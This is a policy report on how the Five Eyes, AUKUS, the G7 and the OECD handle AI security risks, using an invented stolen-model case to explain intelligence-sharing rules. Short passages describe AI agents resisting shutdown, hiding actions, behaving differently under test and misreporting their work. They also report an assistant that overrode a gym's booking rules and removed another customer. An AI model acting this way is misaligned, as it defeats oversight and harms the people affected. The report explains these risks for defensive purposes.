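# How the Five Eyes, AUKUS, the G7 and the OECD cooperate on AI security, and where they fall short

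## What are the Five Eyes, AUKUS, the G7 and the OECD, and what can each do about AI?

The Five Eyes, AUKUS, the G7 and the OECD are four groups of allied states, most of them rich democracies, that now deal with the security risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The Five Eyes countries share intelligence, and the AUKUS countries develop military technology together. The G7 (Group of Seven) is a yearly meeting of leaders, and the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an international organisation that collects data and writes standards. AUKUS, announced in 2021, is the only one that planned to work on AI from the start, while the other three date from the Cold War.

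The governments are mostly concerned with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model can drop out of this category without being changed, as more capable ones appear. Several governments have set up an AI institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The American and Canadian bodies share the abbreviation CAISI, so this report calls them the US centre and the Canadian institute.

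### The Five Eyes

The partnership grew out of wartime codebreaking. The US National Security Agency's (NSA) *UKUSA Agreement Release* says that during the Second World War the US Army and Navy each built their own signals intelligence links with Britain and its dominions. Signals intelligence is what agencies learn from intercepted communications and broken codes. On 5 March 1946, the London Signals Intelligence Board and its American counterpart signed an agreement to continue the exchange. It covered every stage of the work, from raw intercepts to decrypted and translated text. According to the BBC's *Diary reveals birth of secret UK-US spy pact*, the two sides would share nearly all their signals intelligence and would not spy on each other, with some room to act alone. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) says Canada joined in 1948, and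 Australia and New Zealand in 1956.

The core members of the Five Eyes are intelligence agencies: the NSA, Britain's GCHQ, Canada's Communications Security Establishment, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau. Their founding text, now known as the UKUSA Agreement, was made between intelligence bodies and kept secret, so no parliament debated it before it took effect. No Australian prime minister knew of it until Gough Whitlam insisted on seeing it in 1973, according to ASD's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022), and the public did not learn of it until 2005.

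The Five Eyes mostly produce secret reporting. On AI, that could mean a warning that a foreign service is trying to break into a developer's network. The five countries' cyber security agencies, such as the one within New Zealand's signals agency, can also publish joint advice.

The Five Country Ministerial is a separate body that brings together the five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers. They met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. The Home Office's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026), which is public, lists AI and national security as one of five priorities. The ministerial does not run the intelligence exchange, although the similar name causes confusion.

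### AUKUS

President Joe Biden and Prime Ministers Scott Morrison and Boris Johnson announced AUKUS, a partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, on 15 September 2021. Its first project, now called Pillar I, was to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (2021) lists four other areas to begin with: cyber capabilities, artificial intelligence, quantum technologies and additional undersea capabilities. Work of this kind became Pillar II.

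In *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, a study for the US Congress, Nicastro (2024) counted at least eight working groups under Pillar II, one of them on AI and autonomy. The three governments can exchange controlled technical information, lend each other staff, run joint tests, and produce or buy equipment together. The Five Eyes, the G7 and the OECD have no comparable way to supply armed forces with new equipment. Outsiders can judge only part of the work, because much of it may be classified. Pillar II's first "signature project" came on 30 May 2026, more than four and a half years after AUKUS was announced. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the project is due to deliver payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles from 2027.

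AUKUS has no founding treaty, only the leaders' 2021 announcement. Britain and Australia later signed a treaty on the submarines at Geelong on 26 July 2025, and the British government laid it before the House of Commons that September, according to the UK Parliament's record *Nuclear-Powered Submarine Partnership and Collaboration Agreement* (2025). The AI work began from the leaders' statement alone, so how far it can go depends on national law. The most important laws here are export controls, which require government permission before goods, software or technology reach a foreign country or person. Nicastro describes how Congress made it possible to exempt Australia and Britain from some American arms export licensing, which the leaders' statement alone could not have done.

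### The G7

Six countries (France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) held the first summit of what became the G7 at Rambouillet, France, in 1975, after an oil embargo helped cause inflation and recession. Canada joined a year later. The European Union also takes part, but sources differ on when it started. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) gives 1977 as the year the European Commission joined, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* dates full participation from 1981. The EU attends every summit but is not one of the seven members and never holds the presidency (Malay Mail, 2026). Russia belonged from the late 1990s until 2014, when the other members suspended it for annexing Crimea.

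The G7 operates by custom and has no charter, legal existence or permanent staff. The presidency passes each year to another member, which hosts the summit, pays for the work and decides whom else to invite. France held it in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027. An AI project therefore depends heavily on whether the next host cares about it.

The G7 mainly produces statements by its leaders. Its best-known work on AI is the Hiroshima Process, which began in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The leaders now find it harder to agree even on statements. The 2025 and 2026 summits both ended without a final joint communiqué, and the leaders issued separate statements on single topics instead. The Council on Foreign Relations sees this as a sign of deepening policy divisions.

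The G7's statements can lead to action. The French Foreign Ministry credits the G7 with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules against money laundering. It also points to a 2025 statement that set up a mechanism for exchanging intelligence on transnational repression, meaning governments' harassment of critics who live abroad. When the G7 gets something done, it is usually because its leaders agreed on a task and someone else had the staff to carry it out.

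### The OECD

The OECD often fills that role for economic and technical policy. It lists twenty countries as having signed its founding Convention on 14 December 1960, and it began work in 1961 as the successor to a European body for economic cooperation. It now has 38 members, whose ambassadors sit on a Council that oversees its work. The OECD's *Members and partners* also describes "Key Partners", including China, India and Brazil, which join policy discussions and surveys without being members. The EU takes part under a protocol to the Convention.

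The OECD has the firmest legal basis of the four groups but the least to do with security in the ordinary sense, as it does not run intelligence operations or equip armed forces. It gathers comparable data, reviews national policies, drafts standards and supplies the G7 with analysis on AI and other subjects.

| | Five Eyes | AUKUS | G7 | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Member | Member | Member |
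| United Kingdom | Member | Member | Member | Member |
| Canada | Member | No | Member | Member |
| Australia | Member | Member | No | Member |
| New Zealand | Member | No | No | Member |
| France, Germany, Italy, Japan | No | No | Members | Members |
| European Union | No | No | Takes part, never presides | Takes part under a protocol |
| 29 other countries | No | No | No | Members |
| Rests on | Secret 1946 agreement, later extended | 2021 leaders' statement; a UK-Australia treaty for submarines | Custom | 1960 Convention |
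| Main product | Secret intelligence reports | Military equipment and joint trials | Leaders' statements | Data, policy reviews and standards |
| Power to bind members by vote | None | None | None | Yes, through Council Decisions |

Only the United States and the United Kingdom belong to all four groups. Canada helps write G7 statements on AI and receives Five Eyes intelligence, but it is outside AUKUS. Australia builds military AI with the Americans and British but has no seat in the G7, although the host can invite it, as Canada did in 2025. France, Germany, Italy and Japan are full members of the G7 but have no right to Five Eyes intelligence. Any of them may still receive some case by case, since Five Eyes agencies also work with partners outside the agreement.

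### Binding and non-binding commitments

A state that breaks a binding commitment violates international law, and the other parties can hold it responsible. A non-binding commitment is a political promise, and a government that drops it risks embarrassment and some loss of trust.

The OECD makes both binding and non-binding agreements. A Decision of its Council binds every member except those that abstained when the Council adopted it. A Recommendation is not binding, though the OECD expects the governments that adhere to one to do their best to carry it out. The OECD's AI Principles, a set of general standards for trustworthy AI, are a Recommendation. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, adhering governments have agreed to promote and implement them. If one of those governments let companies sell an AI system that plainly fell short of the Principles, other members could complain, but they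 could not point to a broken legal duty, as they could if the Council had adopted the same text as a Decision.

An agreement can be effective without being binding. The Five Eyes exchange has lasted eight decades on a text that most of the people it affected had never seen, because each agency gets something from the others that it would miss. Governments can also agree a non-binding text in months and revise it when the technology changes, which is an advantage with AI. However, a new government can abandon such a text without giving notice.

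A record that leaders discussed something is weaker still. In June 2026 G7 leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" in AI, as iTnews reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, but that discussion does not oblige anyone to create one.

### Four kinds of risk

Misuse, in which a person, a criminal group or a state uses a model to do harm, is the risk that gets the most public attention from these governments. Cyberattack is the clearest case. Attackers and defenders race to find flaws in software first. A model that finds flaws quickly can help either side, but defenders must then write a repair and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine.

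In June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber security agencies warned that AI is shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, but added that the same tools can strengthen defence (New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, 2026). This is a judgement by officials with access to secret reporting, and their public call to action is mainly advice to organisations. The other main worry about misuse is that a model could guide someone with little training through steps in making a biological weapon that used to require an expert. A mistake here could do far more harm than a breached network, and a software update could not reverse that harm.

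Theft of models is a separate problem. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which takes enormous computing power to produce but very little to copy. Once thieves have a copy, the developer can't monitor how people use it or cut off abusers. The thieves can also train away its safeguards, so poor security at one company becomes a problem for every country.

Unsafe military use covers AI systems that armed forces deploy deliberately but that fail, for instance by misidentifying a target or by leaving commanders too little time to check their decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that some experts also fear rapid progress in AI could raise the risk of nuclear conflict. Allied forces want interoperability, which means different countries' systems can work together without being identical, but a fault in one country's system can then mislead another country's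 troops.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. An AI agent might keep pursuing a task after its operators try to shut it down, or hide what it is doing because hiding helps it finish. People disagree about how likely a serious case is. This is also the risk that the four groups are least suited to handle. Intelligence agencies watch adversaries, and a loss of control may not involve one. The people best placed to see early signs work at AI developers and the AI institutes.

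The categories overlap in practice. For example, a hostile state could steal a model, use it for cyberattacks and then lose control of it.

### Why a state would cooperate

The simplest reason to cooperate is that the harm crosses borders. A hospital in Wellington may run the same software as a bank in London, so a flaw that an AI model finds in one system would also exist in the other. A pathogen would spread whichever country's laboratory or AI company was involved.

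The leading models are also concentrated in very few countries, mainly the United States, followed by China. Other countries depend on being given access. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre reports that it is using frontier models and working with their providers to understand the risks, but it can do this only as long as the providers and their governments allow it. In June 2026, the United States barred all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from two models made by the American company Anthropic. The United States also depends on its allies, though less strongly. American forces and companies use networks in allied countries, and a warning picked up in Australia or Canada may concern an American laboratory.

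Governments also fear being the first to impose rules. Suppose Canada alone required every frontier model to pass months of tests before release. Developers might launch elsewhere, Canadian firms would wait for tools that their competitors already had, and dangerous uses could still reach Canada from abroad. Canada would bear most of the burden and get little of the protection. If every large market had the same requirement, developers would gain little by avoiding one of them. Similarly, a government that holds back a weapons system for more testing worries that a rival will not do the same. An agreement among allies only partly eases that worry, because the rival is usually outside it.

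Cooperation also creates risks. An agency that passes on a warning may reveal how it got the information. Each additional government that holds a copy of a model gives thieves another place to steal it from, and an attacker can learn from a detailed test result what the model is good for. These risks fall mainly on the country with the most to share, which for frontier models is the United States, while much of the benefit goes to allies that have no such models.

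## How does Five Eyes intelligence sharing work, and what can it tell allies about AI?

The Five Eyes agencies exchange most of their signals intelligence automatically but tightly control who else may read it. A warning about AI would often have to reach someone outside the agencies, such as a developer, a police force or another government, and those controls would slow it down.

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which officers of a foreign intelligence service discuss a very large file whose name and size match the weights of an American company's frontier model. Soon afterwards ASD, the Australian agency, intercepts traffic showing that the service keeps a copy on a rented server in Tokyo. The rules applied to this invented case below are real. They are mostly American, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, has released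 many of its rules.

### The UKUSA Agreement in operation

The UKUSA Agreement still underlies the exchange, but its current text is secret. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) reports that campaigners who sued for it obtained appendices dated up to 1961 but not the current text. The latest main text they knew of dates from 1956. One version from October 1956, which NSA and GCHQ officials had agreed only informally, is in the same file as *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) by the London Signals Intelligence Board, Britain's signatory.

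Under the 1956 text, a partner may withhold what it learns from foreign communications only if the other agrees. It may withhold techniques more freely, when its special interests require, as long as it notifies the other and describes what it is withholding. An appendix commits both sides to share raw traffic, finished reports and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request".

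Practice seems to have stayed close to this. In 2023 the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee described "unparalleled levels of integration" among the five countries, according to Prospect, a British magazine. Prospect adds that they share signals intelligence in real time, without anyone checking each item first.

In the stolen-weights case, all five agencies could therefore hold both intercepts almost at once. But the messages would sit among a huge number of others until an analyst read them and realised that the file was an AI model. The obvious check is to ask the company whether the file is theirs, but that has to wait because asking would reveal some of what the agencies know.

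The UKUSA agreement also covers only signals intelligence on foreign communications, and its 1956 definition of a foreign country excludes the United States and the Commonwealth. If the company tells the FBI how the thieves got in, the agreement does not oblige the Americans to pass that on.

### Who may read the report

An NSA analyst now writes a report on the theft and classifies it by how much damage a leak would do. A separate marking shows which foreigners may see the report. The volume on foreign release in ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* defines four such markings.

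| Marking | Meaning | Effect in the stolen-weights case |
|---|---|---|
| NOFORN | No release to any foreign government or other foreign entity unless the originating agency consents | The other four countries do not see the report |
| REL TO | Release only to the countries or organisations listed | With all five countries listed, the allies can read it |
| RELIDO | The originator leaves the decision to a disclosure official | The allies wait for that official |
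| DISPLAY ONLY | Listed foreigners may look but may not keep a copy | An allied officer reads it in the room and leaves without it |

The US marking NOFORN, "not releasable to foreign nationals", applies to Five Eyes partners too. British and Australian officers work inside the NSA, but the marking can bar them from documents their colleagues can read. They may see only a sanitised version that the originator has approved, according to *What's the Policy on Sharing NOFORN With Second Party Integrees?*, a leaked NSA document published by The Intercept. Foreigners who live permanently in the United States cannot see NOFORN material either, according to the US Department of Defense's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*.

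Before American officials can mark the report for release, ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* requires them to find that sharing it fits US policy and brings the United States an identifiable benefit. They also need confidence that the recipient will protect it. A report about a stolen frontier model should pass these tests easily, since an attack on an allied network could spread to American ones.

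The company's name is harder to share. American intelligence rules generally treat a company incorporated in the United States as a "US person", and agencies may not give foreigners non-public intelligence about US persons without specific authority. The version shared with allies might therefore mention only "a US AI developer". Britain's AI institute may have tested the stolen model and learned what it can do in a cyberattack, but it could not pass the relevant findings to ministers without knowing which model the thieves have.

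ODNI's *ICD 403* instructs US intelligence agencies to write reports that they can release to foreign partners and to keep restrictive markings to a minimum. Individual analysts may still mark reports too strictly, because doing so rarely gets anyone into trouble, while an agency can lose its source if a report leaks.

### Originator control

Japanese police could seize the server in Tokyo, but Japan is outside the Five Eyes. ASD found the server, and under originator control, the agency that produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see or use it. The NSA would therefore have to ask ASD before telling Japan.

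The rule appears in several agreements. In the 1956 text, Britain and the United States each promise to seek the other's agreement before dealing with a third party on communications intelligence. They also agree not to pass each other's items to Canada, Australia or New Zealand without consent, unless they have arranged otherwise. A 1961 security agreement between the two governments, which Privacy International obtained, adds that the recipient may use information only for the purpose it was given for.

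The American version is in the originator control volume of ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*. It restricts action as well as reading. An agency that receives a report with this marking needs permission before using it to open an investigation, run an operation or start a legal case, so the FBI could know about the Tokyo server and still have to wait for permission to investigate.

Under ODNI's rules, an American originator must review a request within three days and should normally decide within seven. If the request is urgent, it has 24 hours. It must give written reasons for a refusal, and the requesting agency can appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. None of this binds ASD, which works under Australian rules. The American criteria for foreign release also prohibit passing on another government's intelligence without its consent, so an appeal to the Director could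 not override a refusal by ASD.

ASD might have good reason to refuse. If police arrive at the server a few days after the thieves discussed it, the thieves will suspect that someone is reading their messages. Australia could then lose a source that would have revealed the next theft.

Originator control can also protect people. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar. Inaccurate Canadian intelligence about him reached the United States, and American officials detained him and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A country that can attach conditions to its intelligence has some chance of preventing such treatment. However, governments have counted their own oversight bodies as third parties, so a parliamentary committee may need a foreign agency's permission to examine intelligence that its own country's agency received.

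In 2006, NSA staff reported that avoiding the originator-control marking on counterterrorism intelligence had increased dissemination by 75 percent, according to The Intercept's *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018), which reproduces the internal note. The figure doesn't show whether anyone made better decisions, but it suggests that many of those reports could have been shared more widely all along. The guidance on markings and originator control is more than a decade old, but ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance* still lists both volumes.

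### What the company hears

The company needs a warning it can act on, but few of its staff will have security clearances. The agencies therefore use a "tearline", a portion of a report that gives the substance without the sensitive detail, usually at a lower classification. The name comes from a line across the page, below which was the part the reader could safely tear off and pass on. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires a tearline for most threat reports under originator control.

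The NSA would remove anything that identifies the source or the operation, along with any foreign intelligence that the providing government has restricted. In this case it would cut the intercepted messages, the officers' names, ASD's part in the discovery and probably any mention of Tokyo. The company might learn only that a foreign intelligence service has probably obtained a particular model's weights, and that it should look for large outgoing transfers over a certain period. The company could not judge the evidence itself, so if it found nothing in its own logs, it would have to decide whether to trust the agency or the logs.

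ODNI allows seven days for a routine tearline request and 24 hours for an urgent one. "Urgent" means an imminent or immediate threat to US persons or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure. A theft that has already happened may not count as imminent, and a danger that falls mainly on New Zealand does not meet the definition.

Sharing intelligence with private companies is also difficult. The 1956 text forbids either partner to give communications intelligence to anyone who will exploit it commercially, unless the other partner consents. Telling a company that its model has been stolen is hardly commercial exploitation. But if the intercepts also describe how the foreign intelligence service's engineers improved the model, those details would be valuable to the company and its competitors, including British and Canadian ones.

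If the company asks for the full report, its staff will need clearances, and non-citizens could not read a version marked NOFORN. These restrictions may exclude some of the people who know the model best. Anthropic, for example, employs foreign nationals, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the American ban of June 2026 expressly covered them.

Under the American rules, a routine request to lift originator control followed by a routine tearline request could take two weeks. Urgent handling could cut that to two days or less. Even two days would probably be too late to stop the thieves from making more copies of the model. A warning would still help the company close the breach before it lost its next model, and it would give allied cyber agencies time to prepare for attacks. Those agencies could also turn parts of the warning into public advice.

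### What intelligence can reveal about AI

Intelligence agencies are good at finding out what foreign governments want to hide. On AI, that includes secret military programmes, purchases of restricted chips, plans to steal models and the groups that use AI in attacks. Agencies can also learn what foreign officials believe about their own systems, though those officials may be wrong.

Companies hold much of the evidence of AI misuse. RUSI cites a case in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. If a model is stolen, its developer can't see how the stolen copy is used, and intelligence may be the only way to find out who is using it.

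Allies can learn much less from intelligence about whether a domestic company's model is safe. The Five Eyes exchange covers foreign communications, and the law restricts what agencies may collect and share about their own countries' companies. Finding out whether a model hides its intentions or helps with a biological weapon also requires testing it, which is done by developers and the AI institutes. Britain and Canada have a separate partnership for this work. In the stolen-weights case, intercepts could show who has the file, but the original would have to be tested to find out how dangerous it is.

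### AI inside the agencies, and NSPM-11

The agencies also use AI. A model can translate intercepted messages, summarise long documents or pick out a few items from millions for a human to read. New Zealand has said that its cyber security centre uses frontier models, but there is little other public evidence on the agencies' use of AI. The most detailed public instructions on using it are American.

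On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Trump ordered the agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers and to close the gap between the tools available to the public and those available to national security staff, which suggests that some American analysts had weaker tools than ordinary subscribers.

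Trump also ordered standard methods for testing AI systems and plans for a test range, and required the systems to be reliable and controllable. The memorandum gives no figures on how many analysts use AI or how often it misleads them. Both numbers matter to allies. If a model mistranslates an intercept at the NSA, the error can reach four other countries in a finished report. If two agencies use the same model, they may make the same mistake and treat their matching conclusions as independent confirmation.

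NSPM-11 mentions allies in only one sentence. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on threatening foreign AI, and the Secretary of State must develop a strategy to engage "allies and partners" and share findings "as appropriate". Trump set no deadline for this, although most of the surrounding orders have deadlines of 90 or 120 days. Allies would receive analysis at American discretion, and the sentence does not mention access to models or data.

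The same passage defines the threat to include foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American economic security or strategic competitiveness. The definition is not limited to adversaries, so read literally it could cover an ally's regulation of American AI companies, though the memorandum names no country.

The terms for companies were firmer. US agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with willing firms to protect advanced AI, including from malicious "distillation", in which someone trains a rival model on another model's outputs. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. With such a partnership in place, the NSA might already have a trusted contact at the company in the stolen-weights case.

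### Obstacles to shared data and models

Trump also ordered "joint AI data and model exchanges", but only across the American national security agencies. Extending them to the Five Eyes would be difficult, partly because of release markings. ODNI wrote its marking rules for documents and did not address trained models. Under those rules, a document that combines portions with different release markings takes the most protective one. If officials applied the same logic to a model trained on thousands of reports, a few NOFORN documents could put the whole model off limits to allies. Originator control would be even harder to apply, because it is difficult to remove one agency's contribution from a trained model if that agency withdraws its consent.

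Lawfare reports that differences in allies' technology and cyber security standards also make it hard to connect their systems. A shared database is only as secure as its least secure user, so the country with the most valuable data has reason not to share it until the others catch up.

Dependence on American suppliers is also a worry. NSPM-11 requires US agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or secretly alter an AI system they rely on. A British or Australian agency could ask for the same clause, but a contract with an American company would not protect the agency from an order by the US government. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* warned in March 2026 that allies might look for alternatives to US data platforms, especially if they feared that Washington would misuse their intelligence.

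### When partners hold back

Press reports from 2025 describe Five Eyes governments limiting what they shared on several occasions. On 21 August CBS News reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had signed a directive on 20 July to stop sharing intelligence on the Russia-Ukraine peace talks with the other four countries. CBS relied on US intelligence sources, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Trump's intelligence chief ordered halt to intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks*. The order reportedly did not cover information diplomats had obtained or intelligence on US military planning and aid to Ukraine. The White House did not respond to CBS, and the reason for the order is unknown. In 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* still referred to "allegations".

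For years, Britain helped the United States find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean so that the US Coast Guard could stop them and detain the crews. In September 2025, American forces began destroying such boats instead. By November, Britain had stopped sending intelligence on them because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit, according to unnamed sources cited in CNN's *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025). The same sources said Canada would continue to work with the Coast Guard but did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes.

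The next day, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report on Britain a "false story" but gave no details, Psaledakis, Spetalnick and colleagues reported for Reuters. He also said that nothing had changed that impeded Washington's ability to act, which could be true even if Britain had paused one small stream of intelligence. The British High Commission in Trinidad told the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian that it does not comment on intelligence matters. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, wrote to Gabbard on 20 November to ask whether the reports were accurate.

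The pause is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, though the legal concern behind it is real. International lawyers argued in Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* that states must not provide intelligence for unlawful strikes. The same reasoning could apply to AI if, say, an American targeting system used British intercepts in a way that British lawyers considered illegal.

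The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Peter Navarro, a Trump adviser, wanted to expel Canada from the Five Eyes. Navarro called this "crazy stuff", but the newspaper stood by its reporting, according to GZERO Media.

Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* argues that intelligence officers see limits on sharing as routine. A service that worries about misuse usually restricts one topic or adds a condition and continues to share everything else. The limits reported in 2025 fit this pattern, as each covered a single subject. The partners also have a lot to lose from a real break. In a British tribunal judgment, Mr Justice Burton quotes a statement that foreign governments provide "a significant proportion" of what British agencies know about terrorists and other threats.

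The general exchange looks dependable, but an ally can't count on receiving everything about a subject that another government is negotiating over, and AI may well be such a subject. If Washington were in talks with the government whose spies had stolen the weights, it might confine the report to a few American offices, as it reportedly did with intelligence on the Ukraine talks. The allies might first learn of the theft when someone used the stolen model against their networks.

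## What have the Five Eyes governments said publicly about AI threats?

The five countries' cyber security agencies publish advice because most people who run hospitals, banks or power grids will never see a secret intelligence report. Between November 2023 and May 2026, the agencies issued at least five joint texts on how to build and run AI systems securely. In June 2026 the heads of the agencies warned that AI would transform cyber risk within months, and in August the countries' home affairs and security ministers made a few promises. None of these texts is legally binding.

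### The joint guidance, 2023 to 2026

The first text was a set of guidelines with many authors from outside the Five Eyes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, led the work with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Agencies from 18 countries, including every G7 member, endorsed the guidelines on 27 November 2023, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI systems, and recommend building security in from the start. Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, called them "an historic agreement", but they are suggestions that developers can ignore without breaking any rule.

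In April 2024 all five countries published NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which directly addresses model theft. It advises organisations to encrypt a model's weights, keep the encryption keys in a separate hardware device and store the weights in an isolated part of the network. It also recommends two-person control, which requires two authorised people to act together to reach the weights, so one bribed employee or one stolen password is not enough. These measures would have made the theft in the stolen-weights case harder. However, the agencies wrote it for organisations that run models built by someone else. Developers usually hold the most valuable weights, and the agencies referred them back to the more general guidelines of 2023.

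NSA's *AI Data Security* followed in May 2025. Canada's agency did not sign it, though it signed the texts before and after. A model learns its behaviour from data, so anyone who can alter the data can alter how the model behaves. For example, an attacker who slips mislabelled files into a virus scanner's training data could teach it to ignore a particular virus. The guidance lists ten practices, such as recording where data came from and digitally signing each version so that tampering can be detected. Another is to classify an AI system's output at the same level as the data that went into it, which could make the output as hard to share with allies as the original data. The guidance also advises buyers to consider asking suppliers to certify that a model contains no data known to be compromised. That certificate has limited value for a model trained on much of the web, because no supplier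 can check all of that data.

On 3 December 2025 Germany and the Netherlands joined the five countries in publishing CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the computers that control physical equipment, such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic signals. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, check that they have a good reason to use it, test and govern it properly, and keep human oversight and failsafes. Much of the text concerns accidents. A model may become less accurate after a plant changes its production process, or raise so many false alarms that staff miss a real one. Staff who rely on AI for years may also forget how to run the equipment by hand.

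The newest of the five texts is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a document on AI agents that came out on 1 May 2026. Agencies from all five countries wrote it.

| Subject and date | Five Eyes countries | Other countries | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure development, November 2023 | All five | 13, including France, Germany, Italy and Japan | Developers |
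| Secure deployment, April 2024 | All five | None | Organisations running models built by others |
| Data security, May 2025 | All except Canada | None | Organisations using AI in daily operations |
| Industrial control systems, December 2025 | All five | Germany and the Netherlands | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |
| AI agents, May 2026 | All five | None | Government, critical infrastructure and industry |

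These texts contain no classified information, so a government can show a draft to others, such as the German government, without permission from whoever supplied the information. This makes it easy to change which governments are listed as authors.

### What the agencies advise on AI agents

An AI agent is a system, built around a model, that can use tools such as email or payment software and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The agencies describe five types of risk. An agent may have too much access, its developers may have configured it badly, or it may behave in ways nobody intended. Faults can also spread between connected agents and tools, and it can be hard to tell afterwards what caused an action.

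Their main answer to the first risk is the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The Australian Signals Directorate text illustrates the danger with an invented company that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save time, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, and starts changing contracts and approving payments. The logs show these as the actions of a trusted agent, so the theft goes unnoticed for longer.

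Suppose the company had instead allowed the agent only to read invoices and draft payments to approved suppliers. The agent's credentials would expire when each job ended, and the system would check the agent's permissions at every request. A person would have to approve each payment, and the system's designers, not the agent, would decide which actions needed approval. The attacker could still break into the tool, but could only read some invoices and draft a payment that a person might reject.

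Least privilege works even if nobody notices the attack and the model follows the attacker's instructions. This matters because, as the agencies acknowledge, filtering a model's inputs only partly prevents such manipulation. The drawback is inconvenience, since someone has to approve the payments, which is the work the company bought the agent to avoid.

It also helps when there is no attacker. The agencies warn that AI agents may exploit loopholes, behave differently during tests or misreport what they have done to avoid being shut down. This warning is the closest any of the five texts comes to discussing loss of control.

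In August, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of the unintended behaviour described in the guidance. An account that could change only its own user's bookings would have prevented the removal.

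The agencies recommend using AI agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Yet they begin the same text by saying that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, so some organisations were evidently already using them for riskier tasks than the agencies advise.

### The warning of 22 June 2026

Six officials signed NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026): the heads of the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres, the NSA's cybersecurity director and the acting director of CISA. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They did not say what would happen within those months, so the prediction is hard to check.

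They addressed company boards and executives more than technical staff, and the full title of the version in Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) ends with "why leaders must act now". This makes sense, because an IT department usually can't decide on its own to replace an expensive old system or take a profitable service offline. The officials asked leaders to do five things:

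- disconnect systems that do not need to be online
- install security fixes faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive fixes
- limit who can reach critical systems, and require strong proof of identity
- rehearse the response to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen

The joint statement contains no figures and names no model, attack or study, so an executive who read nothing else had to take its claim about months on trust. The officials probably had evidence, as New Zealand's NCSC was already using frontier models and told organisations to prepare for a significant increase in flaws and incidents. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, described the statement as the latest sign of growing alarm among Western governments, after the American ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models that month.

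The statement commits the five governments to almost nothing. The officials promise no money, joint tests, access to models or deadlines. They call sharing threat information critical to collective security, but they already do this. New Zealand described its own programme, which includes publishing more advice and making security part of government technology purchases from the start.

The officials also told defenders to use AI because attackers already do. This advice fits poorly with the guidance on AI agents from seven weeks earlier. An agent that defends a network may need to read logs, change settings and disconnect machines. Those permissions are close to the broad access to critical systems that the agencies had said organisations should never grant.

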